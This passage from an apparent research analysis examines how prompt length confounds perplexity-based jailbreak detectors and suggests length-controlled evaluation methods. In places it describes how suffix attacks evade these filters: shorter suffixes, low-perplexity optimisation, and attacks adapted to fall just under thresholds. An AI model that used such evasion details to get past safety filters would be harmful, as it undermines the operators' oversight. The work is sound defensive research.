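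The line is really a curve that flattens as prompts get longer. A 1% increase in length lowers perplexity by about 5% between 36 and 48 tokens, but by only about 0.3% between 528 and 1,028 tokens. Over the narrow range of lengths in the 2023 data, the curve is easy to mistake for a straight line. The reproduction also included attacks of up to almost 2,000 tokens, and the slope was shallower for those longer than about 200 tokens. The post treats the long and short prompts as two populations. Dilution would flatten the slope for long prompts even if the two groups differed only in length, though their requests may have differed too.

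According to the post, prompts with a working suffix became increasingly hard to distinguish from the starting points as they approached 1,000 tokens. In the table, a suffix after a 1,000-token request raises the perplexity from 10 to just over 12. Perplexity varies much more than that between ordinary documents on different topics.

The simulation assumes that the request does not significantly affect the suffix's probabilities, which the post calls "a big assumption". It would be a poor one for ordinary prose, as the passage about the Great Fire of Rome showed. A request probably helps much less in predicting a suffix of jumbled tokens, since few of them continue its subject. The simulation also works under the weaker assumption that the suffix's surprisal after the request does not change systematically as requests get longer. A researcher could check this by attaching the same suffix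 to requests of several lengths and comparing the surprisals of its tokens.

The close match shows that dilution is enough to produce the line, but it does not establish the four values. The curve depends only on the product of the suffix's length and its excess surprisal, so a 20-token suffix averaging 13.3 nats per token would give the same curve as a 28-token suffix averaging 10.1. The request perplexity of 10 also looks low for a short sentence read from its beginning. It is close to the scores of the starting points, whose repeated exclamation marks are very easy to predict.

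The post then asks whether perplexity is a good basis for detection if the pattern is "mostly an artifact" of the calculation. The slope is an artifact of averaging a suffix of nearly fixed size with requests of different lengths, but the line is high because the suffix tokens really are improbable. Their simulated perplexity of 25,000 is about half of what GPT-2 would give if it assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. The post suggests looking at individual tokens and subtracting the predictive entropy from each surprisal, a method that belongs with other scores that do not average over the whole input.

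### Did the classifier correct for length or recognise the attacks by their size?

A classifier can use token count as context for the perplexity, judging whether a score is high for an input of that length. It can also use token count as evidence in its own right, because the attacks in its training data tend to have a certain size. Both uses appear in the odds that an input is an attack, given its score and its length:

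odds = prior odds × length ratio × score ratio

length ratio = P(length | attack) / P(length | benign)

score ratio = P(score | attack, length) / P(score | benign, length)

The score ratio compares inputs of the same length, so it measures what perplexity adds once length is known. The length ratio measures only how the collected attacks and benign prompts differ in length. Both ratios help a classifier predict the label, and training it to do so doesn't separate them.

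As an invented example, suppose that 80% of attacks and 5% of benign prompts have between 34 and 51 tokens. The length ratio for that band is then 16. With Alon and Kamfonas's mix of data, it would raise the odds of an attack from about 1:118 to about 1:7 before the classifier used perplexity. Now suppose that 0.1% of attacks and 60% of benign prompts have more than 100 tokens. The length ratio would then divide the odds for a long prompt by 600, so a long attack would need a far more extreme perplexity to be flagged.

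The lengths of the attacks make this a realistic concern. With the values in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, 95% of simulated attacks have between 34 and 51 tokens. The range is narrow because the attack code fixes the suffix length and the requests are all short, but jailbreaks don't require either. Jain and colleagues found that perplexity filters caught the attack less often when the suffix was cut from 20 tokens to 10 or 5. A 10-token suffix with the simulated perplexity, placed after a 14-token request, would give a 24-token prompt with a perplexity of about 260. That prompt would pass both of the 2023 thresholds and be shorter than almost all the simulated attacks.

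The simulation gives good evidence that the score ratio was large too. A typical attack has about 42 tokens, and its starting point, with exclamation marks in place of the suffix, has about 34. The request is the same, but the perplexity rises from between 10 and 20 to well over 1,000, a jump that the small difference in length cannot explain. The comparison exaggerates the difference a filter would measure in practice, because real users rarely end a message with twenty exclamation marks.

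Alon and Kamfonas do not report a length-only baseline or results within length bands, which would show how much each ratio contributed. Their appendices give histograms and scatter plots of perplexity and length for each dataset.

A length-only baseline would be the same LightGBM classifier trained on token counts alone. A high score would mean the test data were easy to separate by length, and much of the 99.1% might be specific to this collection. A low score would be harder to interpret because attacks were so rare. If 5% of the benign test prompts were as long as a typical attack, flagging all prompts in that length range would produce more than 2,000 false alarms for about 350 attacks, and F2 would be under 50%. Token count could still have decided most of the cases where perplexity was not enough.

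A more revealing baseline would classify by token count only the prompts that scored above 400, which by the estimate above were about 350 attacks and 270 benign prompts. If token count separated these almost perfectly, the cut-offs would need examining next. A rule that ignores high perplexity only in prompts of fewer than, say, 15 tokens would carry over to longer attacks, but one that flags it only between 34 and 51 tokens would miss them.

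Results within length bands would isolate the score ratio. An evaluator could compute the AUROC of perplexity on only the attacks and benign prompts with, for example, 30 to 60 tokens. A value near 1 would show that perplexity identifies suffix attacks without help from length, while a value near 0.5 would mean that the detector had relied on length. The starting-point comparison makes a high value likely in this band. The available attack data are much less informative about how the classifier would treat a suffix attack of 100 tokens or more, since the plots of Alon and Kamfonas's machine-generated attacks extend only to about 60 tokens.

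An 80-token request with an ordinary perplexity of 30, followed by the simulated suffix, makes a 108-token prompt with a perplexity of about 170. Neither of the 2023 thresholds would flag it. In the reproduction, SQuAD prompts of 100 to 800 tokens mostly scored between 10 and 90, so a filter that compared the attack with benign text of the same length would have a fair chance of catching it. The trained classifier might well miss it, because its training data would have included thousands of benign prompts of that length and hardly any suffix attacks. Training the classifier on the short attacks in the reproduction's datasets and testing it on the long ones would show whether it does, at least for prompts short enough that the suffix still affects the average.

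### When jailbreaks are longer than ordinary prompts

Token count did not visibly help the 2023 classifier detect jailbreaks written by people. In the reproduction's plots, these jailbreaks mostly have perplexities of 20 to 60, with a few as high as 150, and lengths from about 50 to 1,200 tokens. The densest part of the SQuAD plot is at perplexities of 20 to 50 and lengths of 150 to 300 tokens. The two groups overlap on both axes, so a classifier that uses only perplexity and length has little basis for separating them.

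Later evidence does not directly test perplexity and token count together. Pratap and colleagues mention the classifier with token count in their 2026 audit, but they ran a filter with a ten-token sliding window. It flagged none of the 100 handwritten jailbreaks, so the result does not show whether length would have helped. Their figures for another defence, which deletes a fixed share of each prompt, imply that the jailbreaks averaged almost 400 tokens, about nine times the length of the simulated suffix attacks. A classifier that had learned the length of the 2023 attacks would therefore have learned the wrong length for these jailbreaks.

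A rule in NVIDIA's toolkit uses length in the opposite direction. It divides the length of the input by its perplexity, measured with a larger version of GPT-2, and flags the input when the result exceeds 89.79, so higher perplexity makes an input less likely to be flagged. A prompt with a perplexity of 30 is flagged at a length of about 2,700, while a suffix attack with a perplexity of 1,800 would need a length of more than 160,000. A separate rule for suffix attacks scores the beginning and end of an input. It applies only to inputs of more than 20 words, which excludes the very short benign prompts that caused false alarms in 2023.

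NVIDIA set the default threshold at 89.79, the mean ratio for jailbreaks in a mixture of public datasets. The median was 47 for jailbreaks and 2.4 for other prompts, so the ratio separates the groups to some extent. At the default threshold, the rule catches 31% of the jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of the other prompts. When NVIDIA's developers inspected the false positives, they found some mislabelled examples and many prompts resembling system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a model. Such instructions tend to be long and fluent for legitimate reasons.

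This score still depends on length after dividing by perplexity, and the division can strengthen that dependence because perplexity tends to fall as inputs get longer. On the illustrative curve, a 500-token text is 25 times as long as a 20-token text, but its ratio of length to perplexity is more than 100 times as high. The documentation reports no length-only baseline, so counting tokens alone might catch as many of these jailbreaks as the full rule does.

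## How can length be held fixed by stratification or adjustment?

To find out what perplexity adds beyond length, an evaluator has to compare attacks with benign inputs of the same length. Stratification sorts the inputs into length bands and makes every comparison within a band. Adjustment estimates the score a benign input of a given length would normally get, then judges each input by how far its score is from that estimate. Both methods need only scores, token counts and labels, so an evaluator can apply them to a finished experiment without running the language model again.

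### How length creates or hides a signal

Suppose a test set has 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, each either short or long. The score depends only on length, and every short input scores higher than every long one. 90 of the attacks are short, but only 10 of the benign inputs are. AUROC is the average result over all 10,000 pairs of one attack and one benign input:

| Attack | Benign input | Share of pairs | Chance that the attack scores higher |
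|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | 81% | 1 |
| Short | Short | 9% | 0.5 (a tie) |
| Long | Long | 9% | 0.5 (a tie) |
| Long | Short | 1% | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.90 when the bands are pooled but 0.50 within each band, so the score adds no information beyond the token count.

Length can also hide a real signal. Suppose attacks score 1 nat higher than benign inputs of the same length, with a standard deviation of 1 nat in each group, and long inputs of both kinds score 2 nats lower than short ones. This time, 90% of attacks and 10% of benign inputs are long.

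| Attack | Benign input | Share of pairs | Average lead of the attack (nats) | Chance that the attack scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 81% | −1 | 0.24 |
| Long | Long | 9% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Short | Short | 9% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Short | Long | 1% | 3 | 0.98 |

The AUROC is about 0.76 within each band, but about 0.34 when the bands are pooled. An evaluator who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the score was worse than guessing. A filter with one threshold for all lengths, set to flag 5% of benign inputs, would catch 3% of these attacks. With a separate threshold for each band, set to flag 5% of the benign inputs in that band, it would catch 26%.

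### Matching attacks with benign inputs

The most direct form of control is to build a test set in which both classes have the same lengths. D'Agostino (1998), in *Propensity Score Methods for Bias Reduction*, describes the usual procedure in medical research, where investigators match treated patients with similar untreated ones. For a detector, it would go as follows:

1. Put the attacks in random order.
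2. Take the first attack and find the benign input closest to it in length.
3. Accept the pair only if the difference is within a preset limit, say 10% of the token count.
4. Remove both from the pool and go on to the next attack.

Matching suits data with few attacks and many benign inputs. In D'Agostino's example, investigators matched 749 babies born late with babies from a pool of 9,241 born at term.

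Janes and Pepe (2006) warn in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* that an ordinary pooled AUROC will be too low even when it is computed on a matched test set. In the hidden-signal example, suppose that matching leaves half of each class long and half short. Half of all attack-benign pairs still mix the two bands, and the pooled AUROC is 0.69 instead of 0.76. Matching stops length from favouring either class, but variation in length still adds noise to the score. To remove that noise, the evaluator has to compare each attack only with benign inputs of the same length.

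Researchers sometimes change the lengths of the inputs instead of selecting among them. *Rift* (2026) tests an internal measurement of language models that is meant to reveal deception. The measurement depends on length, and the prompts that told a model to lie were longer than the honest ones. *Rift* therefore put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The average measurement for honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179, against 0.238 for the lying prompts, so padding closed about a quarter of the gap. The two groups remained perfectly separable on all 20 facts tested.

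Padding would be a poor way to control for length when measuring perplexity, because repeated tokens lower perplexity. Cutting long benign inputs to the length of the attacks is safer, but like padding, it leaves differences other than length. For example, the lying prompts in *Rift* contained role-play instructions that the honest ones lacked, and padding would not remove that difference.

### Measuring AUROC within length bands

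Stratification by length keeps all the data. The evaluator chooses the edges of the length bands before looking at the results, then reports the AUROC of perplexity in each band with the number of attacks and benign inputs it contains. Reporting every band also lets readers check the evaluator's conclusion. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, in three bands of prompt length, for models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It describes the errors as similar across the bands, which is true for the original Llama Guard, but the error for Llama Guard 3 falls from 49.6% in the shortest band to 33.4% in the longest.

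The evaluator has to choose weights to combine the bands into one figure. If the AUROC is 0.95 for short inputs and 0.60 for long ones, equal weights give 0.78. Weighting by the number of attacks gives 0.92 if 90% of the attacks are short and 0.64 if 90% are long. Weighting by the number of attack–benign pairs could give a different figure, because it also depends on how many benign inputs are in each band.

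Janes and Pepe weight by attacks, or in their setting by patients with the disease. Their method adjusts the whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the area under this curve. For the adjusted curve, every length gets its own threshold, chosen so that the same share *t* of benign inputs of that length exceeds it. The height of the curve at *t* is the share of all attacks that exceed the threshold for their own length:

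adjusted curve(t) = w₁ × ROC₁(t) + w₂ × ROC₂(t) + …

where ROC₁(t) is the true positive rate in the first band and w₁ is the share of attacks that fall in it. The area under the adjusted curve is the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign input of the same length.

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, give a simple way to compute this area. For each attack, they take the share of benign inputs of the same length that score lower, counting ties as half, and then average those shares over the attacks. If three attacks outscore 90%, 75% and 60% of the benign inputs of the same length, the adjusted AUROC is 0.75. Janes et al. caution that the area includes false positive rates that nobody would accept in practice, and recommend also reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. In the hidden-signal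 example, the true positive rate is 26% at a 5% false positive rate.

Prostate cancer screening closely parallels the example in which length created the signal. Doctors screen for the cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels, and they also have more cancer. Janes and Pepe point out that some of the test's apparent accuracy on a pooled ROC curve therefore comes from age. The pooled curve also doesn't show that a single threshold for all ages produces many more false alarms among older men.

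### Setting a threshold for each band

The same idea gives a working filter. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, divide texts into length intervals of equal width and set a separate threshold in each. Their detectors look for machine-written text, but the procedure works with any score:

1. Collect *m* benign inputs in the band and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
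2. To allow a false positive rate of α, set the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
3. Flag a new input in that band if its score is above the threshold.

With 999 benign inputs in a length band and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. This method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses ranks and so does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. The target holds on average if new benign inputs in the band resemble the collected ones.

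Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how much the threshold needs to move. They cut human-written passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews to various lengths and scored them with GPT-2. The average cross-entropy had a mean of 5.48 nats and a standard deviation of 1.37 at 10 tokens. At 200 tokens, the mean was 3.46 and the standard deviation 0.42. (The 200-token sample contained few news articles, so the mix of texts was not quite the same.)

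If these scores are roughly normal, a threshold that flags 5% of 200-token inputs lies at about 4.15 nats. A prompt filter that applied this threshold to 10-token inputs would flag about 83% of them. Janga and Zhan's detector flags text that is too predictable, so the shift had the opposite effect. A threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens produced only 1% at 10 tokens.

Separate thresholds multiply the data needed, because Hyndman and Frazier's rule of thumb of about 1,000 benign inputs for a 1% threshold now applies to each band. The procedure can produce a 1% threshold from as few as 99 inputs, but that threshold is unreliable. In Janga and Zhan's simulations, thresholds from 100 inputs had actual false positive rates between 0.02% and 3.7%, excluding the most extreme 5% of runs. With 1,000 inputs, the range was 0.5% to 1.8%. For bands with too little data, Hyndman and Frazier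 suggest fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to roughly the highest tenth of the scores and reading the threshold from it.

Short inputs remain harder to classify than long ones even when the false positive rate is the same for both. At a 5% false positive rate, Janga and Zhan's GPT-2 score caught 36% of machine-written passages at 200 tokens but only 4% at 10 tokens, no better than flagging at random. They propose that a detector should return no verdict in any length band where it catches too few targets. A security filter could do the same and pass those inputs to another defence.

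### Modelling the expected score

Bands have edges, and an input of 99 tokens may get a quite different threshold from one of 101. Regression avoids this by treating the expected score as a smooth function of length. The evaluator fits it to benign inputs only:

expected score = c + d × ln(n)

where n is the number of tokens, c is a constant and d is the change in score when length grows by a factor of about 2.7. Log length usually suits prompts better than length itself, because adding 20 tokens to a greeting matters far more than adding 20 to an essay. Even so, the real relationship may bend, in which case a flexible curve will fit better.

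The evaluator then subtracts the expected score from the actual one and divides by the spread that is normal at that length:

standardised residual = (score − expected score) / spread at length n

For the spread, the formula from the discussion of noise, √(b² + σ²/n), is a natural choice. Curves through Janga and Zhan's values at 10 and 200 tokens have c = 7.03, d = −0.67, b = 0.29 and σ = 4.23. An input that averages 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400, then looks very different at different lengths:

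| Tokens | Expected score (nats) | Spread (nats) | Standardised residual | Benign inputs scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.48 | 1.37 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 50 | 4.39 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 200 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 6.0 | practically none |

The middle row depends on the fitted curves, and the last column assumes normally distributed scores. A real application would fit the curves to many lengths.

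The last column is a tail probability conditional on length, meaning the chance that a benign input of the same length would score at least as high. A filter can flag an input if this probability is below, say, 1%. The evaluator can estimate it without assuming a normal distribution by pooling the standardised residuals of all the benign inputs and counting how many are larger than the input's own. Hyndman and Frazier pooled residuals in this way to look for unusual years in French death rates, which gave them 29,240 values instead of only 170 usable ones for each combination of age and sex. They state that pooling is valid only if the standardised residuals have the same distribution at every value of the covariate, which here is length. If residuals are more skewed for short prompts, the pooled tail probability will be wrong for both short and long prompts. An evaluator can check for this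 by counting the false positives in each length band.

Some corrections adjust the mean score but not its spread. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect when a language model's own answers are unreliable. It found that perplexity tended to fall as answers got longer, so it fits a straight line to score against length and keeps the residual.

For a security filter, that would leave the residuals of short inputs too spread out. With Janga and Zhan's figures, a threshold that 1% of benign inputs exceed at 200 tokens is a residual of about 0.98 nats, and about 24% of benign inputs would exceed it at 10 tokens. The same problem appears in real data in their results for Binoculars, a detector that compares the perplexities from two models. Its average score for human text was the same at every length, so the mean needed no correction, but a threshold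 set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens.

Fitting the line to attacks and benign inputs together causes a different error. In the hidden-signal example, long benign inputs score 2 nats lower than short ones, but the gap is only 1.2 nats in the combined data because most long inputs are attacks, which score higher. A correction based on the smaller gap would treat part of the attack signal as an effect of length. With equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, the AUROC of the residuals would be about 0.60 instead of 0.76. The error is much smaller in live traffic, where attacks are rare.

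### Bands that are too wide, too narrow or empty

Inputs in the same band still differ in length, which can leave residual confounding. On the curve fitted to Janga and Zhan's figures, ordinary text scores about 1.5 nats higher at 10 tokens than at 100. If a band covers that range, with attacks mostly near 10 tokens and benign inputs mostly near 100, length will still make the attacks look anomalous. Janga and Zhan tested a band of this width with a target false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate rose from 2.1% at 10 tokens to 8.3% at 100 for GPT-2's average log probability, and fell from 10.6% to 1.4% for Binoculars.

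A common rule is to use five strata. D'Agostino traces it to William Cochran, who found in 1968 that five strata remove about 90% of the bias due to the variable that defines them. The rule transfers poorly to perplexity. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* notes that the 90% figure applies to linear effects, such as a difference between two averages. AUROC is not a linear effect. Prompt lengths are also very uneven, so the top fifth might range from 300 tokens to several thousand. Even if the rule held, the remaining 10% could matter. If differences in length put a 2-nat gap between the average scores of attacks and benign inputs, about 0.2 nats would remain.

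*Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* cites advice to use more than five strata when data are plentiful, and to repeat the analysis with different numbers of strata. It also mentions running a regression within each stratum to remove the remaining bias. For prompts, bands that double in length (10 to 20 tokens, 20 to 40 and so on) would fit the effect of length better than bands of equal width. If benign scores still rise or fall with length within a band, the evaluator should split that band.

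Very narrow length bands contain too few inputs to give stable results, especially when the evaluator also divides the data by language, source or topic. *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies* simulated this problem with the Mann–Whitney measure, which is equivalent to AUROC. With five confounding variables and 1,024 possible strata, the stratified estimates varied by 41.6%, compared with 3.3% for a regression.

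Some length strata may contain only attacks or only benign inputs. The evaluator has to leave these out because they allow no comparison. The software that Janes and colleagues describe ignores strata without attacks and requires at least two benign inputs in every stratum that contains an attack. The calculation can run with two, but that is far too few for a useful AUROC.

Regression can hide a lack of overlap in length between attacks and benign inputs because it produces an expected score for any length. If all the benign inputs have more than 500 tokens and all the attacks fewer than 50, the expected score for the attacks comes entirely from extending the fitted curve to lengths with no benign data. An evaluator should therefore report what share of the attacks had benign inputs of similar length, and limit the conclusions to those attacks.

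### When length stands in for something else

Length often correlates with an input's topic, language or source. Controlling for length removes these differences only to the extent that they correlate with length. In one test, Janga and Zhan cut every passage to exactly 50 tokens and set a single threshold for 5% false positives. The GPT-2 detector still flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

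A security test could go wrong in the same way. If its 50-token attacks all contain English requests, while its 50-token benign inputs are a mix of code, Spanish and product lists, the attacks might score lower for reasons unrelated to length or malice. The evaluator could stratify by source and language as well, but the groups would be smaller. A better design is to make each attack and its benign counterpart from the same text, which is especially practical for instructions hidden in documents.

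### Giving length to a classifier

A classifier that receives both perplexity and token count, like the one Alon and Kamfonas trained in 2023, uses length instead of removing it. Janes and Pepe illustrate the difference with two cases in which a medical marker and a covariate are both normally distributed. Here perplexity takes the place of the marker and length that of the covariate. Their settings imply the following AUROCs:

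| | Weak score, nearly unrelated to length | Strong score, closely tied to length |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Length alone | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score and length combined | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score, adjusted for length | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The combined classifier looks good in both columns, although the score adds little beyond length in either. In the right-hand column, the score also looks good alone, and only the comparison at fixed length shows how little it adds.

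The length-only baseline in the second row is an easy test to include in any study. Janes and colleagues recommend fitting one model with the covariate alone and another with the covariate and the score, then comparing their ROC curves. Both models should be tested on held-out data, because otherwise the results will be too optimistic. The baseline also needs to be flexible. If all attacks have 34 to 51 tokens, and half the benign inputs are shorter and half longer, ranking by token count gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a model that can learn a range would separate the classes perfectly.

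Perplexity can carry a real signal even when the baseline is high, as in the hidden-signal example, where the baseline has an AUROC of 0.90. A low baseline makes it unlikely that length created the result, but length may still add noise, as in the matched test set, where the pooled AUROC was 0.69.

Length-only baselines can also reveal a faulty benchmark. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) evaluates methods for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. Some benchmarks decide correctness by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which favours short answers. On those benchmarks, answer length alone was competitive with the dedicated methods, but it ranked last when another language model judged correctness.

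### Should a filter ignore length?

Adjusting for length measures what the score adds beyond length. An operator may be more interested in how well the filter works, which can differ because an attack often causes part of the input's length. In the earlier example, a 20-token suffix at 9 nats per token follows a 15-token request at 4 nats per token, raising the total surprisal from 60 to 240 nats. Twenty more tokens of ordinary text would have added 80 nats, so adjusting for length removes 80 of the 180 nats that the attack contributed. This is over-adjustment if the aim is to measure the attack's full effect on the score.

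In Vashurin and colleagues' data, translation quality was largely unrelated to length, so they subtracted the length trend from their uncertainty score. For arithmetic problems, where longer answers were more often wrong, they used labelled examples to estimate how quality changes with length, and added that trend back after the subtraction. A security detector can similarly compute a length-adjusted score, then add separate evidence from length, based on how common each length is among attacks and among benign inputs. This keeps the two contributions visible and lets an operator update or drop the length part without retraining the rest.

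Using length can help a detector catch many more attacks. In the hidden-signal example, the best possible classifier with both features has an AUROC of 0.95. When allowed to flag 5% of benign inputs, it catches 76% of the attacks, while separate 5% thresholds in each band catch 26%. Length may also reflect real constraints on the attacker, since a role-play jailbreak needs room to set up its story and an optimised suffix needs enough tokens to work.

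But the sender chooses the length. The classifier in the example reaches 76% by flagging half of all benign long inputs and almost no short ones. If attackers switched to short inputs that stood out by the same 1 nat, it would catch about 1 in 3,000 of them, while the separate thresholds would still catch 26%. Lengthening an attack is easier than shortening it, since padding takes almost no effort. Length is therefore weaker evidence when a filter treats short inputs as suspicious than when it treats long inputs as suspicious.

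In AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares the answers of other models, longer answers tended to win. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) calls a metric "length gameable" if its result changes significantly when a model is asked to be more or less wordy. A tester could check a security filter for the same weakness by padding and trimming a set of working attacks, confirming that they still work, and measuring how many the filter catches at each length.

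## Do windowed and sequential scores avoid the dependence on length?

Detectors that score short stretches or single tokens avoid dilution because they do not average in ordinary text from elsewhere in the input. But they still depend on length, because a longer input produces more scores, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of scores. A running sum has a similar problem, since a longer input gives it more tokens over which to build up by chance.

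### Windowed perplexity

A filter with ten-token windows averages the loss over tokens 1 to 10, tokens 11 to 20 and so on, then keeps the highest average. The model can still read the whole input, because only the averaging is local. In the earlier example, a 20-token suffix at 9 nats per token follows 500 ordinary tokens at 3 nats. The whole prompt has a perplexity of 25, but a window entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100. The window's perplexity would be the same after 5,000 ordinary tokens.

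Jain and colleagues tested whole-prompt and windowed filters in 2023 on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They set each filter's threshold to the highest score it gave any harmful request in AdvBench. On four models, both filters caught every unmodified suffix attack. On the fifth, ChatGLM, the windowed filter caught every attack and the whole-prompt filter missed 1%.

On average, the whole-prompt filter passed 93.71% of harmless AlpacaEval instructions and the windowed filter passed 91.13%, but the effect of windowing varied widely between models. With Guanaco, windowing lowered the pass rate from 94.29% to 83.85%. With ChatGLM, it raised the rate from 95.65% to 97.52%, and with MPT-Chat it raised the rate slightly. Windowing can produce fewer false alarms because each filter has its own threshold, which depends on the most extreme item in AdvBench.

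The thresholds also came from short texts. Harmful requests of this kind have about 15 tokens, so each supplies one or two windows. If none of those windows exceeds a threshold, that is only weak evidence that all 50 windows of a longer prompt would stay below it. The AlpacaEval averages pool instructions of all lengths, so they cannot show whether the longer ones caused more false alarms.

The length of the suffix matters too. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one ten-token window, but a ten-token suffix fills one only if it starts at a window's edge. If two windows split it evenly, each averages (5 × 9 + 5 × 3) / 10 = 6 nats instead of 9. A five-token suffix can reach 6 nats at best, and 4.8 if it is split three and two. The score therefore rises and falls as the request before the suffix gets longer, and adding one word to the request can change whether the filter catches the attack.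 Overlapping windows, which start at every token, solve this for suffixes at least as long as the window.

Jain and colleagues also changed the optimiser to favour low perplexity. The resulting attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. When they varied the suffix length, 32% of ten-token suffixes passed the ten-token filter, as did 27% of five-token suffixes and 17% of 20-token ones. Ten-token suffixes also got the model to comply most often, at 52%, against 34% for five tokens and 32% for 20.

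### More windows, more chances of a false alarm

Suppose that each window of ordinary text has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *w* windows exceeds it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^w

| Tokens | Windows | Benign inputs flagged | Rate per window that would keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
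| 500 | 50 | 39% | 0.02% |

If a study's attacks are longer than its benign prompts, this effect alone will make a windowed detector look better than guessing. If the attacks are shorter, it will hide part of a real signal.

A stricter threshold for long inputs restores the false positive rate but makes attacks harder to catch. If surprisals have a standard deviation of 3 nats and window averages are roughly normal, lowering the false positive rate per window from 1% to 0.02% raises the threshold by about 1.2 nats. A jumbled suffix would usually still exceed the new threshold, but a fairly fluent one might not.

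Real windows are not independent, and some are more likely than others to exceed the threshold. If the scoring model handles Finnish badly, every window of a Finnish prompt may score high, but the filter raises only one false alarm for that prompt. The true rate for 500 tokens would then be below 39%.

Surprisal also depends on a window's position in the text. On the illustrative curve used earlier, the first ten tokens average 5.5 nats, the next ten 4.3, and tokens 91 to 100 only 3.5. With the same noise as above, later windows would almost never exceed a threshold that 1% of first windows exceed, so the filter would flag a 500-token input barely more often than a ten-token one. Actual long prompts probably fall between these extremes, because they contain web addresses, names, tables and code that can raise the surprisal anywhere. An operator can find the real rate only by measuring it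 at several lengths.

Calibrating the threshold on complete inputs, rather than on single windows, helps. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a ten-token sliding window to language models' answers to detect whether someone has manipulated the model that wrote them. It sets the threshold so that at most 5% of the unmanipulated model's answers are falsely flagged. Because this limit applies to whole answers, it already accounts for the repeated chances of error across windows. But it holds only for the mix of answer lengths used in calibration, and a model that began to write longer answers would trigger more false alarms. A separate threshold for each length band would correct this.

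### A window that ignores distant context

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the neural scoring model with a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The bigram counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The model does not score the first token, which has no predecessor. Every later token has the same amount of usable context, so the opening of a text is no longer harder to predict for lack of context.

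Their filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of natural text would pass. They say a fixed window has an advantage over scoring the whole string because every window is the same length as those used to set the threshold. Each score therefore averages over the same number of tokens, but a longer prompt still has more windows and so more chances to be flagged.

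Boreiko and colleagues checked the filter on 27,630 complete instructions of at least 16 tokens, and 99.9% still passed. The instructions averaged about 30 tokens, or 23 overlapping windows. If the windows were independent, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each, the filter would have flagged about 2.3% of the instructions instead of 0.1%. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, which explains part of the difference. The instructions may also be more regular than the code and forum posts used to set the threshold. Neither reason guarantees a low false positive rate for a 1,000-token prompt, which has 993 windows.

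Rejection rates varied widely by language even when the content was similar. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions, 29.0% of the German versions, 0.3% of the English originals, and none of the Korean or Chinese versions. Translations that split into more tokens also have more windows, so length may contribute to these rates, but the study does not separate the effect of length from that of language.

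The number of windows had little to do with why the filter stopped unmodified attacks. For example, PRS, an attack that builds its suffix by random search, produced windows with a median bigram perplexity of about 12 million against Llama 2 7B, some 300 times the threshold. After the researchers adapted PRS to the filter, the median was 36,045, just below the threshold.

In a test on 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time after adapting to the bigram filter. It also succeeded 62% of the time against a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities, and all of those prompts also passed a whole-prompt filter. With thresholds this permissive, the windowed filter gave no more protection than the whole-prompt filter against an attacker who knew about the filter.

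### Scoring individual tokens

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, let the data determine where the suspicious stretch begins and ends. Their method labels every token as ordinary or adversarial and looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost:

- An ordinary token costs its surprisal.
- An adversarial token costs ln *N* + μ, where *N* is the number of printable tokens. This is the surprisal it would have if the attacker had picked it at random, plus an adjustment μ for how common attacks are.
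- Each switch between the two labels costs λ, which discourages the method from marking isolated rare words.

The method flags the prompt if the cheapest labelling contains any adversarial token. It marks a stretch of *k* tokens at the end of a prompt when

k × (average surprisal − ln N − μ) > λ

This condition does not include the ordinary text before the stretch, so that text causes no dilution, but the length of the stretch does matter. With λ at its default of 20, a suffix that exceeds the random-token cost by 2 nats per token must be longer than ten tokens to meet the condition. A stretch with the same excess in the middle of a prompt must be longer than 20 tokens, because it requires two switches.

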